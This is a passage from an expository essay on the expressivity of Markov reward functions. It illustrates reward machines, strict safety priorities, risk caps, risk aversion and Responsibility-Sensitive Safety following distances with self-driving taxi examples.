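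For a set of acceptable policies on the strict reading, the program requires all good policies to have the same return, which must exceed the return of certain bad policies by a margin ε. It then maximizes ε. If the maximum is above zero, the program outputs the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no suitable Markov reward exists.

At the barriers, let a and b be the rewards for left and right at the first, and c and d those at the second. The program needs

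a + c = b + d,  a ≥ b + ε,  c ≥ d + ε

Adding the two inequalities gives a + c ≥ b + d + 2ε. But a + c equals b + d, so ε can't be positive, and the program correctly reports failure.

The program only has to check bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. In the earlier toy problem, with 20 states and 3 actions, each policy has 40 such neighbours, out of about 3.5 billion policies in total. This is enough because any series of single-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one has to pass through a neighbour of the good set. If the good policies beat all their bad neighbours, they also beat all other bad policies.

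The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of the task description. But the description can be very long. A complete ordering of the policies in the toy problem would have 3.5 billion entries.

The method also requires that rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if rewards can take only finitely many values, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof allows only rewards of 0 and 1, and turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. Each statement in the puzzle becomes an outcome, which earns 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The clue "at least one of A, B and C is true" becomes the requirement that an action leading to A, B or C with equal probability beats an action that always earns 0. Finding rewards that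 meet every requirement then solves the puzzle. So a designer who grades driving only as "pass" or "fail" may also lose the fast way to check whether suitable grades exist.

### How common are these tasks?

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how often a random task is expressible. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each set on both readings.

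To vary how similar the policies were, they started with a random policy and made others by flipping a weighted coin in each state and changing the action whenever it came up heads. The more often the coin came up heads, the less alike the policies were.

In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. More tasks were expressible under the looser reading than under the strict one. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and as the policies grew less alike, which Abel and colleagues call perhaps the most striking trend. The barriers explain why. Two optimal policies that differ in only one state have no mixtures, but if they differ in ten states that the agent visits, there are 1,022 mixtures, all of them also optimal, whether or not the designer wants them.

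These results suggest that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to examples constructed for a proof, but they don't show how often a car designer will encounter one. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. People's wishes about driving are also very different from random lists of policies, and many, such as wanting cars to stop at red lights, depend mainly on the present situation.

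In a second experiment, an agent learned from a reward computed by the program, in the grid world with a goal square and a fire square. The agent slipped sideways on 35 percent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Near the fire, they steered at right angles to the direction the agent needed to go and relied on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But to compute the better reward, the designers had to supply both acceptable policies in full.

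### Adding the last choice to the state

The designer can easily fix the barrier problem by splitting the state "at the second barrier" into two, one for a car that went left at the first barrier and one for a car that went right. The reward is 1 for taking the same side again and 0 for everything else. "Left, left" and "right, right" now both return 1, while the dangerous policies return 0. If a lorry blocks the left side of the first barrier, the car goes right twice.

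This reward is still Markov, so the example shows a limit of Markov rewards for a fixed state. A designer who can change the state can get around that limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest treating the program's report of failure as a sign that the state may leave out something the task needs.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to add the missing memory. A reward machine is a small diagram of states with arrows between them. Events such as "passed the barrier on the left" move the machine along an arrow, and the reward depends on the machine's current state. In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and switches to a "has coffee" state at the coffee station. Reaching the office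 earns a reward of 1 in the "has coffee" state and nothing in the "no coffee" state. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward.

The reward may depend on the past if the state includes only the robot's position, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's state, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use it. The larger state gives the agent more to learn, but Toro Icarte and colleagues speed up learning by using each experience several times. After every move, their method calculates the reward the agent would have received in each of the machine's states. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee can therefore still learn the way there.

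Abel and Ho list goals of this kind among those that no Markov reward can capture but that still work with dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind many learning algorithms.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, which limits what it can remember. Four states are enough to penalize a car for its third hard braking, but no reward machine can keep an unlimited count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes an extension that can.

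### What the memory costs

For the barriers, the repair is one extra bit of memory, so it would be odd to say that rewards cannot express the task. On public roads, the designer has to work out which past events matter. The linear program can show that something is missing, but not what. Remembering everything is impractical because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

*Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on this problem by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, says that finding a good way to enlarge the state generally takes "considerable cleverness". In their method, the designer writes the reward in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "previously" and "since", and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state. This removes much of the engineering work, but the designer still has to write the right formula. For example, a formula that rewards a taxi for standing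 still within ten steps of a passenger's request to stop will reward it again at every step it stands there during that time. Bacchus and colleagues prevent these repeated rewards by adding a condition that only the first success after a request counts.

Recent driving research requires similar decisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines to express detailed traffic rules. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds a reward machine to a highway simulator whose original reward covers only speed and collisions. One of its formulas counts a car in front as too close when both of its position coordinates are below 0.1. Although the reward machine can track what follows from that event, a person had to choose the threshold of 0.1.

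Language models can now help write reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses them to turn a description in ordinary language into a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) does the same, and has a second model look at images and label when each event occurs. It treats these labels as unreliable. This matters because a reward machine can carry a labelling mistake into later rewards. If the labelling model reports that a car passed the first barrier on the left when it passed on the right, the reward machine will reward the car for switching sides.

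The repair turns a problem of expressiveness into one of specification. This is progress because the designer now has something to fix, but fixing it requires anticipating which events will matter.

### People who discount the future differently

Memory can also become necessary when a designer combines several people's wishes, even if each person's wishes fit a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its future value fades quickly. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

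| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, and again prefers to put off work for a day. So they always play, which is the worst plan in the table.

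Pitis proves that the problem is general. A combined preference should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, be indifferent between two options whenever everyone involved is, and still favour today's plan tomorrow. If people's discount factors can differ, no Markov combination of their rewards can guarantee all three. The first two requirements make the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. But after one day, the value of future play has shrunk by half and the value of future work by only a tenth, and no single discount factor can produce both changes.

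Letting the weights change solves the problem. After a day of play, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for another day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. This requires storing one extra number per objective instead of the whole history.

The same problem could arise for a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, if one of them is more patient. The robot would need little extra memory, but using it would gradually give the more patient person control. With the discount factors above, the weight on work relative to play grows about 357-fold in ten steps. This approach also ties later decisions to people's initial preferences, so Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade. In one example, a person gradually comes to value occasional play.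 With permanent weights, they play once and then work forever, while with one rate of fading, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, the schedule with fading is worth 3.105 instead of 3.200. Alice and Bob would have to decide whether such a loss is acceptable before anyone could finish writing the robot's reward.

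## Safety before speed: priorities, limits and aversion to risk

Extra memory fixed the tasks in the last section, but it helps less with some ordinary wishes about safety. A passenger might want a taxi to put safety strictly before speed, to keep its accident risk below a limit, or to avoid taking risks with the arrival time. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no scalar Markov reward ranks policies according to these wishes. How much this matters for driving depends on what "express" means and on whether people really have such wishes.

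### Three roads to the university

Suppose the taxi comes to a junction with three roads to the university. The designer subtracts 1 for each minute and a penalty for each collision, with no discounting. The last three columns show the expected return under three penalties.

| Road | Minutes | Collisions per ten million trips | Penalty of 1 million | Penalty of 20 million | Penalty of 100 million |
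|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 29 | 2 | −29.2 | −33 | −49 |
| Bypass | 30 | 1 | −30.1 | −32 | −40 |
| Back road | 35 | 1 | −35.1 | −37 | −45 |

With a penalty of 1 million, one extra collision in ten million trips lowers the expected reward by 0.1 per trip. The minute saved adds 1, so the taxi takes the main road. A passenger who puts safety strictly first would instead rank the bypass first, the back road second and the main road last, because speed matters to them only between roads that are equally safe.

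A penalty of 20 million makes the bypass best but still ranks the main road above the back road. A penalty of 100 million gets the whole order right. For any finite list of policies, some penalty is large enough to do this. To find it, the designer divides the largest difference in travel time (here 6 minutes) by the smallest non-zero difference in risk (here one in ten million). Any penalty above the result, here 60 million, gives the strict order.

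A large collision penalty no longer works once the taxi can choose its route at random. Suppose it takes the main road on one trip in ten and the bypass on the rest. This causes 1.1 collisions per ten million trips, so the strict passenger prefers the back road. But with a penalty of 100 million, the random choice returns −40.9 and the back road returns −45. Raising the penalty to 1 billion corrects the ranking in that case, but a taxi that takes the main road on one trip in a hundred still gets a higher return than the back road. However large the penalty, the same happens if the chance of taking the main road is small enough.

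No method of scoring each policy with a single number can work here, even if the scores don't come from rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that some strict priorities have no real-valued representation. Each level of risk would need its own interval of numbers to fit the faster and slower policies at that level. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of risk than fractions.

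In the weakest sense of "express", a reward function only has to make the right policy optimal, and at this junction one can do this for strict priority. Any penalty above 10 million makes "always take the bypass" the best policy, even if policies may choose between the roads at random, because the return of a random policy is an average of the returns of its roads. But the penalty needed depends on the junction. If a one-minute detour elsewhere avoids one collision in a billion trips, the designer needs a penalty above 1 billion.

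### Only a weighted sum will do

The general result of Skalse and Abate covers any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for speed. If some scalar Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards produces it too:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

If no set of weights works, the designer has no other options as long as the states and the discount factor stay fixed.

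The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which are the weights behind the linear program in the last section and measure how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. The safety return, the speed return and the return of any scalar reward are all linear functions of these counts. If a scalar reward reproduces the ranking, it must give the same return to any two policies with equal safety returns and equal speed returns. Skalse and Abate show that the visit counts of policies fill enough of the surrounding space to extend this condition to every point in it. The scalar return must then be a weighted sum of the safety and speed returns, because any linear function that cannot change while two others stay fixed is a weighted sum of those two.

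The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about groups of people. If a group has a utility function, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's expected utility is the same in both, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered all lotteries over them. Skalse and Abate had to deal with infinitely many trajectories and could use only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

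The theorem applies to four rules for judging a policy by several returns. The first gives one return strict priority over the others. The second maximises one return subject to a minimum on another, as with a cap on accident risk. The third judges a policy by its worst return, and the fourth by how many of its returns reach their targets. None of these rules has an equivalent scalar Markov reward except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already satisfies the cap.

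### A cap on accident risk

Suppose the town limits its taxis to an average of 1.5 collisions per ten million trips. The main road exceeds this limit and the bypass is well within it. The best policy under the limit is to choose between the two roads by tossing a coin, which meets the limit exactly and takes 29.5 minutes on average, less than the bypass takes.

A scalar reward can make the coin toss optimal only if the two roads have equal returns. A penalty of 10 million does this, since both roads then return −31. But always taking the main road is then optimal too, and that policy violates the cap. So under the cap, a scalar reward can make the right policy optimal but not the only optimal one, whereas under strict priority a large enough penalty made the bypass the only best choice. If the designer forbids coin tosses, the bypass becomes the best choice under the cap, and any penalty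 above 10 million gives it the higher return.

Subramani and colleagues prove that even a reward function that scores entire trajectories cannot express the goal that something happen with at least a certain probability, with no credit for exceeding it. To favor collision-free trips at all, the function must score them above trips with a collision, and then a higher probability of a collision-free trip always raises the expected score.

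Bowling and colleagues reply that caps violate two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In their example, an agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time, and receives two rewards. It should maximise the average of the first while keeping the average of the second at zero or above. The first can stand for speed and the second for a safety margin.

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
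| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An agent must choose between a coin flip between RL and RR and getting LL for certain. The coin flip is better because its average second reward of 0 satisfies the constraint, while LL does not. If the agent instead has a 50 percent chance of getting RR whichever option it picks, both options satisfy the constraint. LL is then better because its average first reward is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the coin flip. Independence forbids this reversal.

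The town's cap behaves in the same way. Suppose half of all bookings fall through, and the taxi stays in the depot when they do. The main road then causes an average of one collision per ten million bookings. If the town counts bookings instead of trips, the main road satisfies the cap, and the taxi should take it because it is faster. But the cancelled bookings don't make the main road any safer, because the taxi only reaches the junction when a booking has gone ahead.

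The cap violates Continuity too. A coin flip between LR and RR satisfies the constraint but earns nothing on the first reward, so it is worse than the coin flip between RL and RR and better than LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of these options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the best option has no safety margin to spare, and even a tiny chance of LL breaks the constraint. (The published version of this example uses RR as the option that breaks the constraint, which their own table contradicts. With LL the argument works.)

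The cancelled bookings suggest that a cap on average risk is strange to want for its own sake. It makes more sense as a rule for people who cannot check every decision. A town, for example, can count collisions without knowing how the taxi software weighs them against time.

### Passengers who dislike gambles

A passenger has to catch a flight, and each of the two legs of the trip may involve a ten-minute hold-up. They have left enough slack to make the flight after one hold-up, which carries a penalty of 10, but two would make them miss it, for a penalty of 100. If one route always has exactly one hold-up and another has either none or two with equal probability, the passenger should take the first route, because its penalty is 10 and the other's averages 50.

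A Markov reward that subtracts 10 for each hold-up rates the two routes equally. Other numbers wouldn't help, for the same reason as at the two barriers. The penalties for two hold-ups and for none would have to add up to the same total as the penalties for the two trips with one hold-up, but the totals here are 100 and 20.

Economists usually model aversion to risk by applying a concave function to money or some other quantity, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who prefers $900,000 for certain to a 50 percent chance of $2,000,000. They ask whether a designer can do the same with returns, by finding a second Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the first one's. They prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, and two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then

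G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. Stretching and shifting are the only changes available, and neither makes an agent more cautious. This rules out the exponential, power and quadratic functions that economists commonly use.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some condition on γ is. With γ = 0.2, a reward of 0, 1 or 3 per step orders trajectories exactly as a reward of 0, 1 or 2 does, because the first difference in reward between two trajectories outweighs all later differences. But the two sets of returns are not stretched and shifted copies of each other. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is typically at least 0.9.

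A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares all sequences of states and actions, including ones that cannot occur. If every history leads to its own final state, the designer can assign any number to each final state, and any function of the return becomes possible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but raise their usual objection to rewards built for a single environment.

A reward function can express the passenger's dislike of gambles if it takes earlier events into account, which is not enough to express a cap. The designer can record whether the first leg had a hold-up and, if it did, set the penalty for a second one at 90. The passenger's preferences come from a utility function over whole trips, so they satisfy the four older axioms and violate only the fifth, which allows the reward to ignore earlier events.

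Bowling and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designer dislikes variance enough, the agent should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. A taxi with such a goal would slow down on the last stretch after a run of green lights. No Markov reward makes this behavior the only optimal policy unless the state records how the trip began.

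### Keeping a running total

Remembering every delay would be wasteful when only the total matters. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a single quantity to the state, which they call the stock. It starts at a value the designer chooses and keeps track of the rewards so far. After each step, the new stock is

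c′ = (c + r)/γ

where c is the old stock and r is the latest reward. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the idea in 2011.

The designer then picks a function f, and the agent maximises the expected value of f applied to the starting stock plus the return. For trips of limited length with no discounting, the method can optimise any such f. With discounting, f must meet further conditions. For example, multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change which option is better.

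In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and f penalises any distance from zero. The best policy is to collect three apples if the starting stock is −3 and two if it is −2. They also trained one agent to play the video game Pong and reach different final scores depending on its starting stock. A taxi company could use the same method to give one trained taxi a different deadline for each passenger.

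The method can also maximise conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose the coast road always takes 30 minutes, while the motorway takes 20 minutes on 95 percent of trips and 70 minutes on the rest. The motorway is faster on average, at 22.5 minutes. Over its worst tenth of trips it averages 45 minutes, so a cautious passenger should take the coast road. Over its worst half it averages 25 minutes, which is still faster than the coast road. The designer has to choose the fraction, and the coast road is the better choice only if that fraction is below one quarter.

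For collisions, changing this fraction has much the same effect as changing the penalty. Collisions are so rare that all of them fall within the worst tenth of trips, so averaging over that tenth counts each one ten times as heavily. At the junction with three roads, the main road and the bypass then tie at a penalty of 1 million, rather than the 10 million needed with the ordinary average. A designer who only wants the taxi to be more careful about crashes can therefore raise the penalty instead of adopting a new method.

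Ávila Pires and colleagues require the objective to satisfy a condition much like Independence, and show that their guarantee of finding the best policy can fail when the condition does not hold. A cap on average risk violates this condition for the same reason that the cap reversed the preference in the example with four histories.

### Do people put safety strictly first?

A taxi that put safety strictly first would never leave the depot. A parked taxi is very unlikely to hit anyone, while every trip adds some risk, and no amount of time saved could justify that risk. If the taxi had to make a trip, it would keep slowing down for as long as that made the trip even slightly safer. People who say "safety first" still get into cars to visit friends or buy bread, so they can't mean it quite this literally.

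People who say that safety comes before speed may mean that safety should have a very large weight, which a scalar reward can represent. Transport planners already make such trade-offs explicit when they use the value of a statistical life to decide which junctions to rebuild.

Or they may want the taxi to be safe enough before it tries to be quick. A cap on risk expresses this preference and lets the taxi leave the depot. But a taxi that follows the cap literally gives no weight to risk below the limit. If the limit is 1.5 collisions per ten million trips and the current rate is 1.4, the taxi would let the rate rise to 1.5 to save one second, and it seems unlikely that anyone wants this either.

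The best argument for a limit concerns people outside the taxi. A family living on the main road gains nothing when somebody else reaches the university a minute sooner. They could reasonably ask for a maximum on the risk they bear, however much the time is worth to passengers. But as the coin toss shows, a cap on the fleet's average risk doesn't limit the risk to each person. The town could meet its cap by sending all the dangerous trips past the same house.

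### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues' case against scalar reward is broader than these theorems. Skalse and Abate describe that case as qualitative and partly biological, and say it concerns whether general intelligence is better built on one reward or several. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising a single number carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

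An engineer can't tell from a return of −30.1 whether a taxi was slow or dangerous. With separate records of minutes and collisions, the engineer can see which it was and, if the collision penalty proves too low, score all the old policies again with a higher one. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate during development, but it doesn't rule out a weighted sum for the final ranking.

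Defenders of scalar reward can point out that a cap on risk still implies a trade-off between time and collisions. A common way to train an agent under a cap is to raise the collision penalty while the agent exceeds the cap and lower it while the agent is below it. At the junction, the penalty would settle at 10 million minutes per collision, where the main road and the bypass score equally, so a town that refused to say how many minutes a collision is worth would in effect have chosen that figure.

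Another town with the same cap but different roads would end up with a different trade-off between collisions and travel time. The two towns could then have fewer collisions in total, for the same total travel time, if their taxis took fewer risks where each extra collision saves few minutes and more where it saves many. This is a strong argument for using one weight everywhere if the same people gain the time and bear the risk, but a weaker one if it shifts risk from one group of people to another.

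### What the designer still has to write

Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for both strict priorities and caps, so an agent may still be able to learn to satisfy a wish that no scalar Markov reward expresses. They also sketch a more general method. If the rule that combines the separate returns is smooth, the designer can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the combined score, and keep adjusting the policy to improve it.

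With a cap on collisions, somebody has to choose the limit and decide what it covers, including whether a scraped bumper counts. An average per trip treats a long drive like a short one, and an average per kilometre lets a taxi offset riskier driving with easy motorway driving. These choices replace the choice of a penalty, and they are not obviously easier.

A strict priority needs no limit or penalty, but the designer must decide how finely to measure safety. If the software estimates risk to twelve decimal places, two policies will almost never tie on safety, so speed will almost never affect the choice. If it rounds to the nearest one in a million, all three roads at the junction tie and the taxi takes the fastest.

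Driving rules often produce ties. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", which the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and some rules take priority over others. A rule about staying in lane gives every trajectory that does so a score of zero, so a lower-priority rule about comfort can decide between them. The designer may leave two rules unranked, for example if nobody has decided whether a smoother ride matters more than an earlier arrival. But the car still has to pick a trajectory, and the designer still has to write every measure and most of the ranking.

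The designer also has to choose a format for stating the objective. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formats and determined, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy rankings that the other can. No format was both the most expressive and easy to train with. Reward machines, temporal logic and functions of the average return can each express some ranking that the other two can't. Temporal logic, for instance, only classifies a trajectory as passing or failing, so in an environment without randomness it cannot put three fixed policies in a strict order such as good, tolerable and bad.

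The more expressive formats can also take a lot of work to specify. A format that combines several expected returns needs a separate reward function for every possible combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive range, which means 1,200 reward functions for a toy problem with 20 states and 3 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can train agents on the most expressive formats, and they warn that restricting a format to make it trainable may also reduce what it can express.

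## A car that must always be able to stop

The priorities, limits and attitudes to risk in the last section all concern what happens on a trip, but people also care about what could have happened. A taxi that follows two metres behind another car may reach the university without crashing, but only because the other driver never braked. Most passengers would still object to how it drove.

Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal tasks, after the distinction philosophers draw between what is true and what could or must be true. "Nothing can travel faster than light", for example, is a stronger statement than "nothing does travel faster than light". Their main example is an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent never has to go back, but it has to avoid places it could not get back from.

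### One reward for every road

An ordinary Markov reward can depend on the state s and the action a. Skalse and Abate's modal reward, R◇(s, a, τ), also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For a car, τ reflects tyre grip, brake strength and the habits of other drivers. The modal reward can therefore depend on states the agent could reach but never visits.

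Skalse and Abate's theorem says that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. The designer can build it by fixing τ and setting R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ). The theorem also says that no ordinary reward matches the modal reward in all environments, unless the modal reward is vacuous. This second claim is true by definition, because they define "vacuous" to mean that one ordinary reward gives the right ranking under every τ. It remains to show that some requirement people really have is not vacuous.

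A reward function may be unable to express a preference for safe following distances if the state leaves out the road surface. Suppose a taxi and the car ahead of it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the state records only their speeds and the gap between them. To be able to stop if the other car brakes hard, the taxi needs a gap of 24 m on a wet road and 43 m on snow. On the wet road, following at 30 m is better than following at 50 m, because both are safe and the passenger arrives a second sooner. On snow, following at 50 m is better. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, each policy takes the taxi through the same states and actions on both roads, and so earns the same return. Any ordinary reward therefore ranks the two policies the same way on both roads, and the ranking is wrong on at least one of them.

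One alternative is to penalise crashes and let the taxi learn what distance to keep. This can work well if drivers in its training environment sometimes brake hard. Following at 30 m leads to more crashes on snow than on a wet road, so the same penalty favours a longer gap on snow. But if the taxi trains in a simulator where nobody ever brakes hard, it will learn to follow closely however large the penalty is. Skalse and Abate give this as a reason to tell an agent to avoid risky states as well as unsafe ones. On this view, the modal requirement is partly a precaution against training in a simulation that understates the danger.

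### The same task in two buildings

Abel and colleagues prove that one reward may not work in every environment, using a task in which the wanted behaviour is the same everywhere. An agent first moves at random into one of two places, which we can picture as rooms A and B. It must take action 1 in room A and action 2 in room B. In one building, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other room, so an agent that does the task settles in room A. In another building the effects are swapped, so it settles in room B.

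A reward that depends only on the room can express the task in either building alone. In the first building, the reward is 1 in room A and −1 in room B, and in the second these values are swapped. No single reward of this kind works in both buildings, because it would have to be both higher and lower in A than in B.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, the problem in this example goes away, because a reward of 1 for action 1 in room A or action 2 in room B, and 0 otherwise, works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar problems exist for rewards of this kind too. The following-distance example is harder to fix this way, since its reward could already depend on the action.

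If the designer can list the environments in advance, Abel and colleagues' linear program can search for a single reward that works in all of them by combining the inequalities from each. For the taxi, the return from following at 30 m must be higher than the return from following at 50 m on the wet road but lower on the snowy road, so the program would report failure.

### Turning "able to stop" into a distance

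Driving engineers have a standard way to make the requirement checkable, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving technology company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway has no escape if the cars around it swerve, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident, so long as other drivers behave within reasonable limits. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, and one of its five basic rules is not to hit someone from behind.

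For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)}

where

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking;
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- bᵣ is the least braking the rear car will apply after that;
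- b_f is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming pessimistically that it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because it reduces the gap the rear car needs.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 m and the safe gap falls to about 24 m.

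Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at bᵣ or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collisions occur, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

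Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has much better brakes than the front car. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but the rear car can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car gets about 2.4 m closer to the front car before its better brakes take effect, so at a gap of 1 m it would crash. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

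### What the braking rates assume

The safe gap depends only on two speeds and some fixed numbers, so a Markov reward can use it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a similar formula for the gap in its reward. The reward is the car's speed divided by a desired speed while its distance from the car ahead is safe, and zero otherwise. During a lane change, the distances to all four surrounding cars must be safe.

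A requirement about what could happen has become an ordinary reward, which the first half of Skalse and Abate's theorem shows is possible. The part of τ that matters for stopping is now in ρ, a, bᵣ and b_f. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, treats the response time and braking rates as static parameters, which stay the same from state to state while speeds and positions change. But on real roads, a car's hardest possible braking varies with the surface. On level ground, it is roughly the friction coefficient between tyre and road times 9.8 m/s². The table uses friction coefficients from *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) and keeps the front car's braking at 8 m/s².

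| Surface under the rear car | Friction coefficient | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.80 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.64 | 6.3 | 22 |
| Snow or wet leaves | 0.41 | 4.0 | 43 |
| Ice or standing water | 0.14 | 1.4 | 154 |

The safe gap also depends on how hard the front car can brake. If both cars are on snow and neither can brake harder than 4 m/s², the gap is 18 m instead of 43 m. If the front car could stop dead, the gap would have to be 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the front car is able to brake. A high value of b_f covers more cases but makes the rear car leave such a large gap that it holds up traffic, so they want regulators to set the value. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision because its assumptions are pessimistic.

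Even the meaning of bᵣ is open to choice. Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the rear car is capable of, while *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A designer might therefore choose 4 m/s² because the road is snowy or because harder braking would be uncomfortable for passengers. If cars are 5 m long and all keep exactly the safe gap, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour when bᵣ is 4 m/s² and about 2,500 when it is 6 m/s². Whoever sets bᵣ has to weigh safety and comfort against other people's time, but the formula doesn't show that judgment.

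Putting the distance into a reward also loses the guarantee. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their reward included a risk penalty based partly on RSS distances, with bᵣ fixed at 4 m/s² and b_f at 8 m/s². The penalty cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 percent of runs in the lightest traffic tested, and from 62.7 to 38.8 percent in the densest, but the cars still crashed far too often for a public road. The RSS proof doesn't apply to them, because the penalty is one term in a weighted sum and a car can incur it whenever progress earns more reward. For vehicles on crossing paths, the reward also replaces the RSS distance with an estimate of the time to collision.

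RSS was meant to be a separate layer that checks the planner's decisions, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* combines its reward with such a check, which blocks any action it classes as unsafe. If the gaps in front and behind are both too short and changing lanes is unsafe, the check only allows the car to keep its current speed. RSS would require the car to brake, because it makes the driver behind responsible for the rear gap. Both rules are precise versions of "keep a safe distance", but they require different actions in the same traffic.

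### Making the road part of the state

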